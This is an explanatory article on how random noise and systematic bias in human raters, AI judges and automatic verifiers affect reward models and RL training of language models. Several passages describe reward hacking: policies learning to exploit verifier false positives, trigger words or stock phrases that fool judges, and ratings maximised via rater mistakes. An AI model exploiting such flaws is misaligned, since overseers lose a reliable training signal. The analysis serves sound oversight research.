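# Small systematic overseer biases versus random label noise over long agentic horizons

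## What is the difference between random and systematic error in feedback?

Developers train AI models partly on judgments of the models' own outputs. For example, a person might pick the better of two answers, an AI model might grade an essay against a list of criteria, or a program might run code against a set of tests. An *overseer* is whoever or whatever makes these judgments.

A tired rater who occasionally clicks the wrong button introduces random error, or noise, while a rater who consistently favours long answers introduces systematic error, or bias. In most uses of measurement, the distinction determines how far to trust a result. In AI training, it also matters because the model changes in response to its scores and can adapt to a mistake that recurs.

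### How judgments become a training signal

During reinforcement learning, a language model is the *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output or action. Training adjusts those probabilities to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores mostly come from one of two methods.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with comparisons because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) set out the standard statistical model in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each answer has a hidden quality r, and a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). This probability is 50% if the answers are equally good, 73% if A's quality is one unit higher, and 95% if it is three units higher. Developers then fit a *reward model* so that its scores make the raters'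 recorded choices as probable as possible. The reward model is typically a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

The policy then trains against the reward model's scores, minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Developers include it because the reward model is imperfect, and without the penalty the policy may drift into exploiting that model's flaws. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to fit the reward model for InstructGPT, an early and widely copied example, and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed.

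Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a *verifier*, which checks answers using, for example, an answer key or a test suite. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, describes the usual loop. The policy produces a group of answers to one prompt, and the verifier gives each answer 1 or 0. The training algorithm, most often group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight pass, those two get about +1.7 each and the other six about −0.6 each, so training makes the two more likely and the six less likely. If all eight get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The verifier is a program, or sometimes another model, and can make mistakes. For example,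 a checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2".

### The systematic part and the random remainder

Call the score that an output would get if the overseer judged it exactly as the designer intends its *true reward*. Now fix one task and one output, and imagine collecting many judgments of it. The average gap between those judgments and the true reward is the systematic part of the error, b. Whatever is left over in a single judgment is the random part:

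observed score = true reward + b + random remainder

Random error is what remains after subtracting systematic error, and it averages zero by construction. JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines it the same way and adds that it varies unpredictably when someone repeats the measurement. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) attributes random error in text annotation to ambiguous passages, inconsistent human judgment and randomness in how language models generate their answers.

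The usual illustration of the difference is a shooting arcade. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe a team whose shots land close together but off the bull's-eye, which makes its next shot easy to predict in a way that randomly scattered shots are not. Training with reinforcement learning in effect involves making such predictions about errors in feedback thousands of times.

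Suppose a developer averages n independent judgments of the same output. Every judgment contains the same b, so averaging leaves it untouched. The random remainders partly cancel, and if a single one has standard deviation σ, their average has variance σ²/n. The expected squared error of the averaged score is therefore

squared error = b² + σ²/n

If a score on a scale from 0 to 1 has a bias of b = 0.02 and noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.4, the standard deviation is twenty times the bias. In a single judgment, the noise therefore contributes 400 times as much as the bias to the expected squared error.

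| Judgments averaged (n) | Random part, σ²/n | Systematic part, b² | Typical error (square root of the sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.0004 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.0016 | 0.0004 | 0.045 |
| 400 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.028 |
| 1,600 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 0.000016 | 0.0004 | 0.020 |

The random and systematic parts of the error are equal at n = 400. Adding labels improves accuracy a great deal up to that point but barely helps beyond it. Going from 400 labels to 10,000 costs 25 times as much and reduces the typical error from 0.028 to 0.020, where it stays no matter how many more labels the developer buys.

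The formula needs the judgments to be independent, and with AI judges they often are not. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a standard correction, in which n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. They measured a correlation of 0.21 in a bank of ten AI judges, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine is equivalent to 2.2. The effective number of judges cannot exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.21 even a thousand judges would count for fewer than five. These shared mistakes are systematic error, because on certain items most of the judges err in the same direction, and a larger panel of similar judges would do the same.

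The formula overstates the harm of bias in one respect, because it counts a constant offset as error and training mostly ignores constant offsets. An overseer who adds 0.02 to every score changes nothing in RLHF, because comparisons reveal only differences in quality, and nothing in GRPO, because the algorithm subtracts the group average. Fang and colleagues give a parallel from ordinary statistics. In their simulated data, adding one unit to every measurement of a variable left its estimated effect on an outcome at 0.49, while random error shrank the estimate to 0.29, so noise was the worse problem there. Bias matters for training when it differs between outputs the policy could choose. For example, an overseer who adds 0.02 only to long answers gives the policy a small, permanent incentive to write them.

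### Yes-or-no rewards and J

A verifier that returns only 0 or 1 can fail in two ways. A *false positive* is a bad output that it rewards, and a *false negative* is a good output that it refuses to reward. Write FPR for the share of bad outputs it rewards and FNR for the share of good outputs it refuses. If these rates are the same for all tasks and all kinds of output, then

E[observed reward | true reward] = FPR + J × true reward, where J = 1 − FPR − FNR

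The left-hand side is the average reward the verifier gives to outputs of a given true quality. It equals FPR when the true reward is 0 and 1 − FNR when the true reward is 1. With an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, bad outputs receive an average reward of 0.1 and good ones 0.8. The difference, 0.7, is J (Youden's index), which would be 1 for a perfect verifier. Because GRPO subtracts the group average, the FPR term drops out, and J is the fraction of the true signal that remains.

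A verifier can only err upwards on a bad output and downwards on a good one, so even purely random flips have a nonzero average error and, by the earlier definition, contain some b. But these flips don't change which outputs training favours. All bad outputs gain the same average reward and all good outputs lose the same average reward, so no bad output gains on another, and good outputs stay ahead of bad ones as long as J is above zero. The useful definition for training is therefore the one that *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) adopts. An error is **random** if, given the true reward, it does not depend on the task or on any feature of the output. It is **systematic** if it does depend on such a feature, and so recurs whenever the feature does.

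How much random flipping can the signal take? If a verifier flips each verdict with probability p, then J = 1 − 2p, as Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, work out for their own experiments. Flipping one verdict in five leaves J at 0.6. The signal disappears only at p = 0.5, where the verifier is a coin, and reverses only beyond that. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, put J into a simplified model of GRPO without a KL penalty. Let B be the probability that the policy gives a bad answer, η the learning rate and s the standard deviation of the rewards. Then

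rate of change of B = −η × (J/s) × B²(1 − B)²

Every factor on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J alone determines the direction of change. If J is above zero, bad answers become rarer, but more slowly when there is more noise. If J is zero, the policy drifts, and if J is below zero, the policy learns to give wrong answers.

When errors are systematic, a high overall J can hide a complete failure on some answers. A verifier might be perfect except that it accepts any output containing one particular word. If that word appears in 1% of the policy's good answers and 1% of its bad ones, the measured J is 0.99. But the verifier accepts every answer that contains the word, so J among those answers is 0. If the policy comes to use the word every time, J falls to 0 overall and the verifier gives no useful training signal. Egashira and colleagues built verifiers of this type,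 with trigger words such as "Certainly" and "python", and some of their training runs stalled or collapsed. They also distinguish the two kinds of error by FPR and FNR, which stay constant during training when errors are random but can change with the policy when errors are systematic.

A false positive that the policy can learn to produce is an **exploitable error**. Gupta and Joshi add that the policy must trigger the error often enough for training to reinforce the behavior. A loophole that never appears in the sampled answers earns no reward, so it has no effect. The definition doesn't require the policy to intend or understand the exploit, since training makes rewarded outputs more common either way. Systematic false negatives instead train the policy to avoid certain outputs. If a checker rejects correct answers in one format, the policy can switch to another, and it may lose little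 by doing so.

### A chance mistake that repeats

Some errors don't fit neatly into either category. Suppose an annotator compiling an answer key accidentally types 42 where the answer is 24. The slip was random, but the verifier will now reward 42 and reject 24 every time that task comes up. Such slips behave like noise across the whole set of tasks, but on this one task the error is a fixed bias of the largest possible size, and repeated attempts will not average it out.

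The slip's effect depends on the policy. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong label *inactive* if the policy never produces the answer it names, and *active* if it sometimes does. In both cases the FNR on the task is 1, because the verifier rejects every correct answer. If the policy never writes 42, the FPR is 0 and J is 0, so the policy learns nothing from the task and the computing time is wasted. If 30% of its wrong answers are 42, J is −0.3 and each visit to the task trains it towards the mistake. Training on correctly labelled tasks works against this, because what the policy learns there carries over. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on wrongly labelled tasks at first rises along with accuracy on the rest.

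Much of the apparent disagreement in this literature comes from treating random and systematic error as the same thing. Plesner and colleagues flipped labels at random each time a task came up, and state that their controlled experiments do not cover a verifier's persistent blind spots. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained on reference answers that stayed wrong throughout, including real human errors in translating questions into database queries. The two papers' titles contradict each other, but Gupta and Joshi argue that their findings mostly do not, because they concern different kinds of noise. Whether an error is random depends on what is repeated. A verifier that errs at random can give a different verdict when it checks the same answer again, whereas a mistyped answer key stays wrong unless a second annotator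 redoes it. If all the annotators share the habit that causes an error, recruiting more from the same pool will not help.

### Two horizons

"Long horizon" can refer to the *task horizon*, the number of steps in one attempt at a task, or the *training horizon*, the number of updates made to the policy during training. Each attempt at a task produces a *trajectory*, the full sequence of actions and observations. An agent that repairs software by reading files, editing them and running tests may take hundreds of steps. One horizon can be long while the other is short. In RLHF, as Lambert explains, the whole answer usually counts as a single action, so the task horizon is one step however long training lasts. Egashira and colleagues ran 500 updates, with 256 answers in each, on arithmetic problems that each take one response.

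Whether a small bias does more harm than heavy noise depends on whether the long horizon is the training run or the task. Over a long training run, fresh random errors have many chances to cancel out, but the policy also has many chances to find an exploitable error, so more updates tend to make bias more harmful relative to noise. The comparison is less clear over a long task. Small errors in the same direction can add up across steps, but a single random misstep can also leave the agent in a state it cannot recover from, and later errors then cannot cancel it out. It also matters whether the overseer judges each step or only the final result, because a single judgement of the result has to serve as feedback on every action that led to it.

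Almost all the controlled evidence concerns the training horizon. In a search that ran to September 2026, Gupta and Joshi found audits of the verifiers used for long agentic tasks, but no study that trained a policy on such tasks and measured how the verifiers' errors affected it.

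## What kinds of mistakes do human and AI overseers make?

Before training a model on an overseer's judgments, researchers can test the overseer on outputs of known quality and count its wrong verdicts. Much of the error is systematic, meaning it depends on some feature of the output, such as its format or whether a usually reliable model wrote it.

### People who check a capable model

Human overseers increasingly judge answers to questions they could not have answered alone. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this, starting from an apparently encouraging result by Bowman and colleagues (2022). People who talked with a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model did alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

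Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, participants who ended with the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with a wrong one. People who sent none did best. That pattern fits a much simpler strategy of answering if you know the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy is more accurate than either the person or the model alone, because each knows things the other doesn't, but it catches none of the model's mistakes on questions the person can't answer. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. The evidence for this reading is indirect, since people may also have sent more messages on harder questions.

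For their own experiments, the researchers chose two-option questions that few participants could answer from memory, covering contract law, evidence law, medicine and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, talked with GPT-3.5 about them and then revised their answers (full results are in the extended version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). GPT-3.5 had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly, so participants would have scored 75% by copying those answers. Their initial answers were 55% correct, barely above guessing. Those who only talked with the model reached 69%, significantly below 75%. Another group, which first read arguments that the model had written for both options, reached 73%. This group also did better than the first on the questions the model got wrong, though that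 comparison was exploratory.

In the main experiment, people had more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions, and GPT-4 supplied an answer and its reasoning for every question. The researchers told everyone that GPT-4 was usually right but sometimes wrong, and it answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly. Participants stated their confidence before seeing GPT-4's answer, again after reading it, and a third time after about 20 minutes of web research. Half also received a list of points to research that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer.

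The group without the list reached 74% accuracy and the group with it 73%, both close to the model's own accuracy. Web research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when the answer was wrong. Many took finding nothing against the answer as evidence for it. The effect persisted in a second wave of 39 participants, who earned $15 for every correct answer. The lists may have failed partly because their suggestions were poor. Experts who reviewed the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

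Ten more people did the same task with web search and no AI. They also averaged 73%, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%. Their standard deviation was 12 percentage points, compared with 4 among participants who saw GPT-4's answers without the list. If each person had an independent 74% chance on every question, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points. A standard deviation of 4 means that participants largely got the same questions right and the same ones wrong, as one would expect if they were all following the same source. The web-search group was too small for a firm conclusion, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random, but the comparison suggests how an AI assistant could turn scattered human mistakes into shared ones.

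Recchia and colleagues tested lay judges on two-option questions with simple forms of assistance. They say the bias may be weaker with expert judges or easier material.

### Length, agreement and honest disagreement

Most RLHF data comes from raters who compare two answers without an answer key, so their errors are harder to identify. The best-known suspected error is rewarding agreement with the user. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites an analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views.

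The evidence on length is less direct. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop abstract from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that reward models often give more weight to length and agreement than to factual correctness. It attributes this to annotators' knowledge gaps, limited resources and cognitive biases, but reports no measurements of the annotators. A reward model's preference for length doesn't prove that raters made mistakes, since longer answers may often be better and fitting the model may exaggerate a mild tendency in the data. To show rater error, a study has to hold answer quality fixed and vary only length, agreement with the user or confidence of tone.

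Raters can also disagree without anyone being wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* draws on a dataset in which 100 people labelled each item, for example by deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In a sample of 1,000 items, at least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179. The sample deliberately included many contentious items, but it would still be hard to defend treating every minority label as a mistake. On more sensitive tasks, labels can also depend on who the raters are. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work by Sap and colleagues, who showed that annotators' beliefs and identities influence which texts they label as toxic.

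Whether a dissenting label is an error depends on what the designer intends to measure. If the designer wants to know how offensive a population finds a text on average, a rater who is not offended accurately reports one member's view, and the differences between raters are sampling variation, which averages out as more of them take part. If raters are instead meant to apply a written policy, the same label may be a mistake.

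Recruitment can introduce bias even when every rater answers honestly. Santy and colleagues found that language datasets and models align disproportionately with the views of Western, white, college-educated and younger people.

### The rater-state hypothesis

Working conditions might also change a rater's judgment. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that raters under sustained stress, for example from reading about abuse or self-harm all day, come to prefer answers that offer immediate acknowledgment and unconditional validation. They call this *rater state bias* and say they have no direct evidence of it in preference data. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers have faced disturbing material, high quotas and little support.

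Their model of the effect is simple. Let p₀ be the probability that an unaffected rater prefers answer A, δ the change in that probability under stress, and f the fraction of labels that stressed raters produce. The observed preference is then

p = p₀ + fδ

If a fifth of labels come from stressed raters and stress raises their preference by 15 percentage points, the average preference rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. Collecting more labels does not remove this bias. Correlation between raters is a separate problem that makes the estimate less precise. In one illustration, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, and they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. All these values are hypothetical, because nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

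The paper makes five predictions. Raters should prefer validating answers more strongly the longer they have been exposed to distressing content. The resulting models should show a strong validating style on prompts about trauma or loneliness and a weak one on neutral questions. Models whose raters worked under different conditions should differ most on distressing prompts. Affected models should devote more of an answer to validation and less to redirecting the user. On borderline prompts, such as those that mention suicidal thoughts, they should offer support where other models give a stock refusal.

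Only the first prediction concerns raters directly, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. Outsiders can test the other four, but a positive result would be ambiguous, because a company could get much the same outputs by deliberately training its model to be warm towards distressed users.

### Which way automatic checkers err

Automatic checkers are easier to audit because researchers can run them on thousands of answers. The simplest type extracts a model's final answer and compares it with an answer key using fixed rules. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers of this type on mathematics in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they also rejected 14% of correct answers on average, 22% on a harder dataset, and over 40% in general science.

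*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers that one such checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct, and a manual check of 200 of these found a single mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, not of all responses as the abstract presents it, so it isn't comparable with Huang and colleagues' 14%. The checker most often rejected correct answers because they included words where the key had only symbols (or the reverse), or because they differed from the key in formatting or notation, such as giving an interval in place of an inequality.

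*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested answer checkers without human or AI graders by rewriting reference answers in ways that preserve their mathematical meaning, so any rejection must be an error. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites, and two configurations of one software library disagreed on 49.9% of them. In one default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on formats the checker was supposed to handle. These errors are systematic because the checker will reject the same misplaced space every time.

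Generative judges, which are language models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, tend to err in the opposite direction. Gupta and Joshi collect pairs of error rates from the studies that measured them. Each pair determines J, the share of the true signal that would survive if the errors were random.

| Checker and test material | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | J |
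|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-matching rule, competition mathematics | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge, same mathematics | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Weak judge with a list of criteria, medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak judge with a list of criteria, science | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

AceMath-7B-RM, tested in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025), is a clear exception to the leniency of model-based checkers. Its false-positive rate was low, but the test may understate that rate because the wrong answers were artificially corrupted text, which may have been easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes. Its J is not far from that of the language-model judge on competition mathematics, but most of that judge's errors are false positives, which a policy may learn to exploit.

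Tests of computer code usually err by accepting incorrect code, since no test suite covers every input. When researchers expanded 80-fold the tests in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, models' pass rates fell by up to 19–29%. But in one audit, 61.9% of the tests that a language model had written for software repairs were defective and rejected the known correct fix. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends more on what a checker compares and who built it than on whether it is a rule, a test suite or a model.

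Deliberate attacks produce far higher error rates. Gupta and Joshi report that when an answer was only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, with no solution, a judge built on Llama-3-70B accepted it 80.6% of the time on average, and one built on GPT-4o accepted it 14.6% of the time. Both models date from 2024. A policy might stumble on such answers during training, but judges accept ordinary wrong answers far less often than these rates suggest.

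### Why nine judges can count for two

A developer who distrusts one AI judge can poll several, but judges with correlated errors are worth fewer independent ones. The correction that Hossain and colleagues used for this follows from the variance of an average. Suppose that each of k judges makes errors with variance σ², and that the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is then σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k, while n independent judges would achieve σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

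effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applies this to nine models from seven companies, released in 2024 and 2025. It scores each model's verdict on each of 1,000 items as 1 if wrong and 0 if right, then averages the correlation over all 36 pairs of models. On RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers, ρ was 0.44, so the panel had 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99 effective votes. On the main task, which asks how two sentences relate, ρ was 0.39, which gives the headline figure of about 2.2 votes.

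Five of the nine judges gave 1.96 effective votes on the main task, and the other four added only 0.22. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even unanimous verdicts were weak evidence, since they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent.

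Using AI judges from different companies barely reduced the correlation between their errors, which was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. People did better on the sentence tasks, where a panel of ten was equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. However, the answer key for those tasks was the majority view of human annotators, which gives human panels an advantage. RewardBench doesn't use that kind of key, and the AI judges' errors were at least as correlated there.

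Adding more judges to a panel does not reduce a bias that they all share. On RewardBench, for example, all nine judges favoured the answer labelled A, despite a warning in the prompt against doing so.

Majority voting can make a shared bias worse, because adding judges makes the panel more likely to choose the answer each judge is inclined to give, even when that answer is wrong. If a misleading feature of an item gives every judge a 60% chance of error, and their errors are otherwise independent, a majority vote of nine judges is wrong 73% of the time and a majority vote of 99 is wrong about 98% of the time.

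### Error rates change with the model under judgment

An overseer's error rate depends on the outputs it judges. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's solutions without an answer key. When Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics, it caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Its false-positive rate, the share of wrong solutions it accepted, thus rose from 32% to 83%. J can't exceed one minus the false-positive rate, so it was at most 0.17 on the stronger model's work.

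The reason seems to be that weak models make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while strong ones make an early mistake and then reason from it consistently. Zhou and colleagues found that surface errors became rarer as the models that wrote the solutions improved. False negatives depended more on the difficulty of the problem. Judges often solved the problem themselves for comparison, and on hard problems they got it wrong and rejected correct work. Gupta and Joshi report that judges rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

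Rule-based checkers also did worse on stronger models, but by rejecting correct answers. Huang and colleagues found that one of their checkers accepted 92% of correct answers from two strong reasoning models, a lower share than it accepted from weaker models. They attribute the drop to complex questions that only the stronger models could solve, because fixed rules have more trouble matching the answers to those questions.

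These figures come from different finished models on fixed sets of problems, so they do not directly show that a checker's error rate changes as a single policy improves. Huang and colleagues also compared checkers' rewards with GPT-4o's verdicts during training. The rewards from a fine-tuned generative judge eventually diverged from those verdicts as the policy learned to exploit the judge. In training runs studied by Xu and colleagues, a rule-based checker wrongly rejected about 20% of answers on average. The cumulative share of prompts with at least one wrongful rejection reached 46.7% for one model and 50.5% for another by the end of training, but this share can only rise, so it does not show that the checker was getting worse.

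## Does a reward model average out its raters' errors or learn them?

In RLHF, raters' judgments affect the policy only through the reward model, which developers fit to tens of thousands of the raters' comparisons. A mistake that occurs once therefore has little influence on the model. A mistake that raters tend to make when an answer has a particular feature is harder to remove, because nothing in the data distinguishes it from a preference.

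### What the fit does with each kind of error

Statisticians call the standard model of raters' comparisons the Bradley–Terry model. It makes p, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, the logistic function of the reward gap r_A − r_B. Solving for the gap gives

gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

An even split between the answers means a gap of 0, and a 90% preference for A means a gap of 2.20. The training loss for each recorded choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave it. If many raters judge the same pair, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability of A equals the share of raters who chose A. The trained model therefore reproduces how often raters chose each answer, whatever their reasons.

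Suppose careful raters would prefer A 90% of the time, but each label has a 20% chance of recording the opposite choice. The recorded preference for A is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, and the fitted gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The reward model still scores A higher. More generally, a flip rate of f turns a true preference p into

recorded preference = 0.5 + (1 − 2f)(p − 0.5)

The factor 1 − 2f is the J of a verifier that flips its verdicts at rate f. As long as f is below one half, this factor moves every preference towards an even split without reversing it.

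| True preference | True gap | Recorded with 20% flips | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 53% | 0.12 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

Random label flips mostly mean that developers need more data. A flip rate of f multiplies the signal by 1 − 2f and leaves the sampling error about the same, so telling which of two similar answers raters prefer takes roughly 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many comparisons. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, and 100 times as many at 45%.

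Now suppose two answers are equally good but one is longer, and raters choose the longer one 55% of the time. The true gap is 0, but the fitted gap is 0.20 in favour of the longer answer. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of that estimate is also 0.20, so a developer could not tell the bias from chance. More comparisons reduce the standard error, to 0.02 with 10,000 and 0.002 with a million, but the estimate stays centred on 0.20 instead of 0.

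Adding noise to biased labels doesn't dilute the bias either. In the table, flipping 20% of the labels shrinks the gap for a 55% preference by 40%, from 0.20 to 0.12, and the gap for a 90% preference by more than half. If the 55% preference is a bias towards length and the 90% preference reflects a real difference in quality, the bias grows from 9% of the quality gap to 11%.

A dataset often contains only one label for each pair of responses, so a reward model cannot average out errors within a pair. It averages across pairs, through the features they share. Misclicks on a tax law question and a poem request share no feature that the model could use to predict them, but a rater's preference for long answers affects the labels on both prompts, so the model can learn it.

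*ABC-Align* (2026) simulates a true reward that is a weighted sum of 20 features. The simulation draws annotator noise afresh for every comparison, but its biased teacher model always uses the true weights plus the same shift in one fixed direction. The true weights typically form a vector of length about 4.5, so a shift of length 1 makes the teacher rank about 7% of pairs wrongly. This error rate is low, but a reward model fitted to the teacher's labels will converge on the teacher's weights and keep misranking the same pairs.

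Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that stressed raters prefer validation, and expect this preference to enter reward models in the same way. A shift in preference from 50% to 53% would become a reward gap of 0.12. They also cite evidence from supervised learning that enlarging a dataset does not reliably prevent a model from amplifying the data's biases.

### How much random error can training tolerate?

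*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes an early test, which trained agents on nine games using a reward model fitted to comparisons of 1.7-second clips. In most runs, a program that knew the true score compared the clips, so the researchers could add mistakes at a chosen rate. Their human annotators mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, and simulated mistakes at that rate did little harm in most games.

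The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, where mislabelling significantly lowered the score. Points are rare in that game, so most clips contain none and few comparisons are informative. This probably left too little data for the mistakes to cancel. The training loss included a 10% chance that annotators answered at random, so the method already allowed for some noise.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, moved the question to language. They trained a model with 770 million parameters, tiny by current standards, to summarise Reddit posts and to answer as a helpful assistant. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which also rests on the Bradley–Terry model but adjusts the policy on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. A larger model, fitted to human comparisons, supplied the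 "true" preferences, which the researchers then corrupted in one of three ways:

- Random noise reverses each preference with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise picks an answer with a probability that depends on the true quality gap, so mistakes are commonest when the answers are nearly equal.
- Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to the score of each answer before comparing them.

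They measured success by how often the larger model preferred the trained policy's answer to the original's. Below a noise rate of 30%, another 10 percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The square law for the amount of data predicts such a steepening, since going from 10% to 20% flipped labels multiplies the number of comparisons needed by 1.8, and going from 30% to 40% multiplies it by 4. Even at 45% noise, the trained policy won more than half the time.

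At any given rate, the three types of noise did about equal harm, and Gao and colleagues concluded that the harm depends on the rate rather than the type. But none of the three is a bias that a model could learn, so the experiment did not test systematic error. Random noise does not depend on the answers, stochastic noise depends only on their true quality, and Gaussian noise is drawn anew for each answer, independently of its text. Gao and colleagues intended Gaussian noise to represent a reward model's failure to match human preferences, yet real reward models fail in ways that depend on the text, for example by overrating long answers. The experiment also treated the larger model's scores as truth, so any such habit in that model would not have counted as an error.

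The noise types did differ in how easily the researchers could remove them. Discarding pairs with a small true quality gap improved results under stochastic and Gaussian noise, because mistakes cluster in those pairs. It didn't help with uniform flips, which are equally common whatever the size of the gap.

Newer experiments show a similar tolerance. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random error changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and the labels stayed fixed throughout training. The scaling curve still had the same mathematical shape as without noise, though the fit was slightly looser. The paper's theory predicts this shape for noisy labels only once there are more comparisons, and the researchers suggest that averaging out the noise took more samples.

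In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fitted reward models to ratings on a seven-level scale, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Replacing a quarter of the ratings with random ones did not reduce performance, and the models still learned something useful when half the ratings were random.

Their paper also tests what it calls systematic shift noise, which moves ratings up or down one level with equal probability, whatever the answers contain. It reports near-perfect robustness. Even when every rating had moved, average accuracy on the RewardBench test stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for clean labels. But this noise is random error, and it is mild because moving "better" to "slightly better" does not change which answer wins. A test of bias would have to shift the ratings in favour of one kind of answer.

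Real mistakes are also less evenly spread than simulated ones. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that complex or ambiguous prompts provoke more disagreement, and that reward models tend to memorise the resulting errors. Uneven noise alone does not make a reward model prefer the worse answer. If raters err on 5% of easy comparisons and 40% of hard ones, most labels are still right in both groups, and the reward model learns less from the hard ones. It learns the wrong ranking when most labels are wrong in a group of comparisons that it can distinguish from the rest.

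### The dispute over massive label noise

People who debate AI risk have disagreed about whether such groups are common. In a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism about advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that raters make regular errors that a short description could capture. He concluded that the best predictor of their ratings would also predict these errors, and that a system that learned the ratings perfectly and then maximised them would seek outputs that raters mistakenly score highly.

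Zack M. Davis, through a character in a dialogue, replied with evidence from image recognition that networks can learn the right answer from data in which most labels are wrong. The character asked why biased ratings would then cause a disaster rather than a small loss of performance.

The evidence comes from *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017), which added α randomly labelled copies of each correctly labelled image. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network still exceeded 90% accuracy at α = 100, where only about 11 of every 101 labels are correct, compared with 10.1 if every label were random. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of objects, accuracy stayed above 85% at α = 10.

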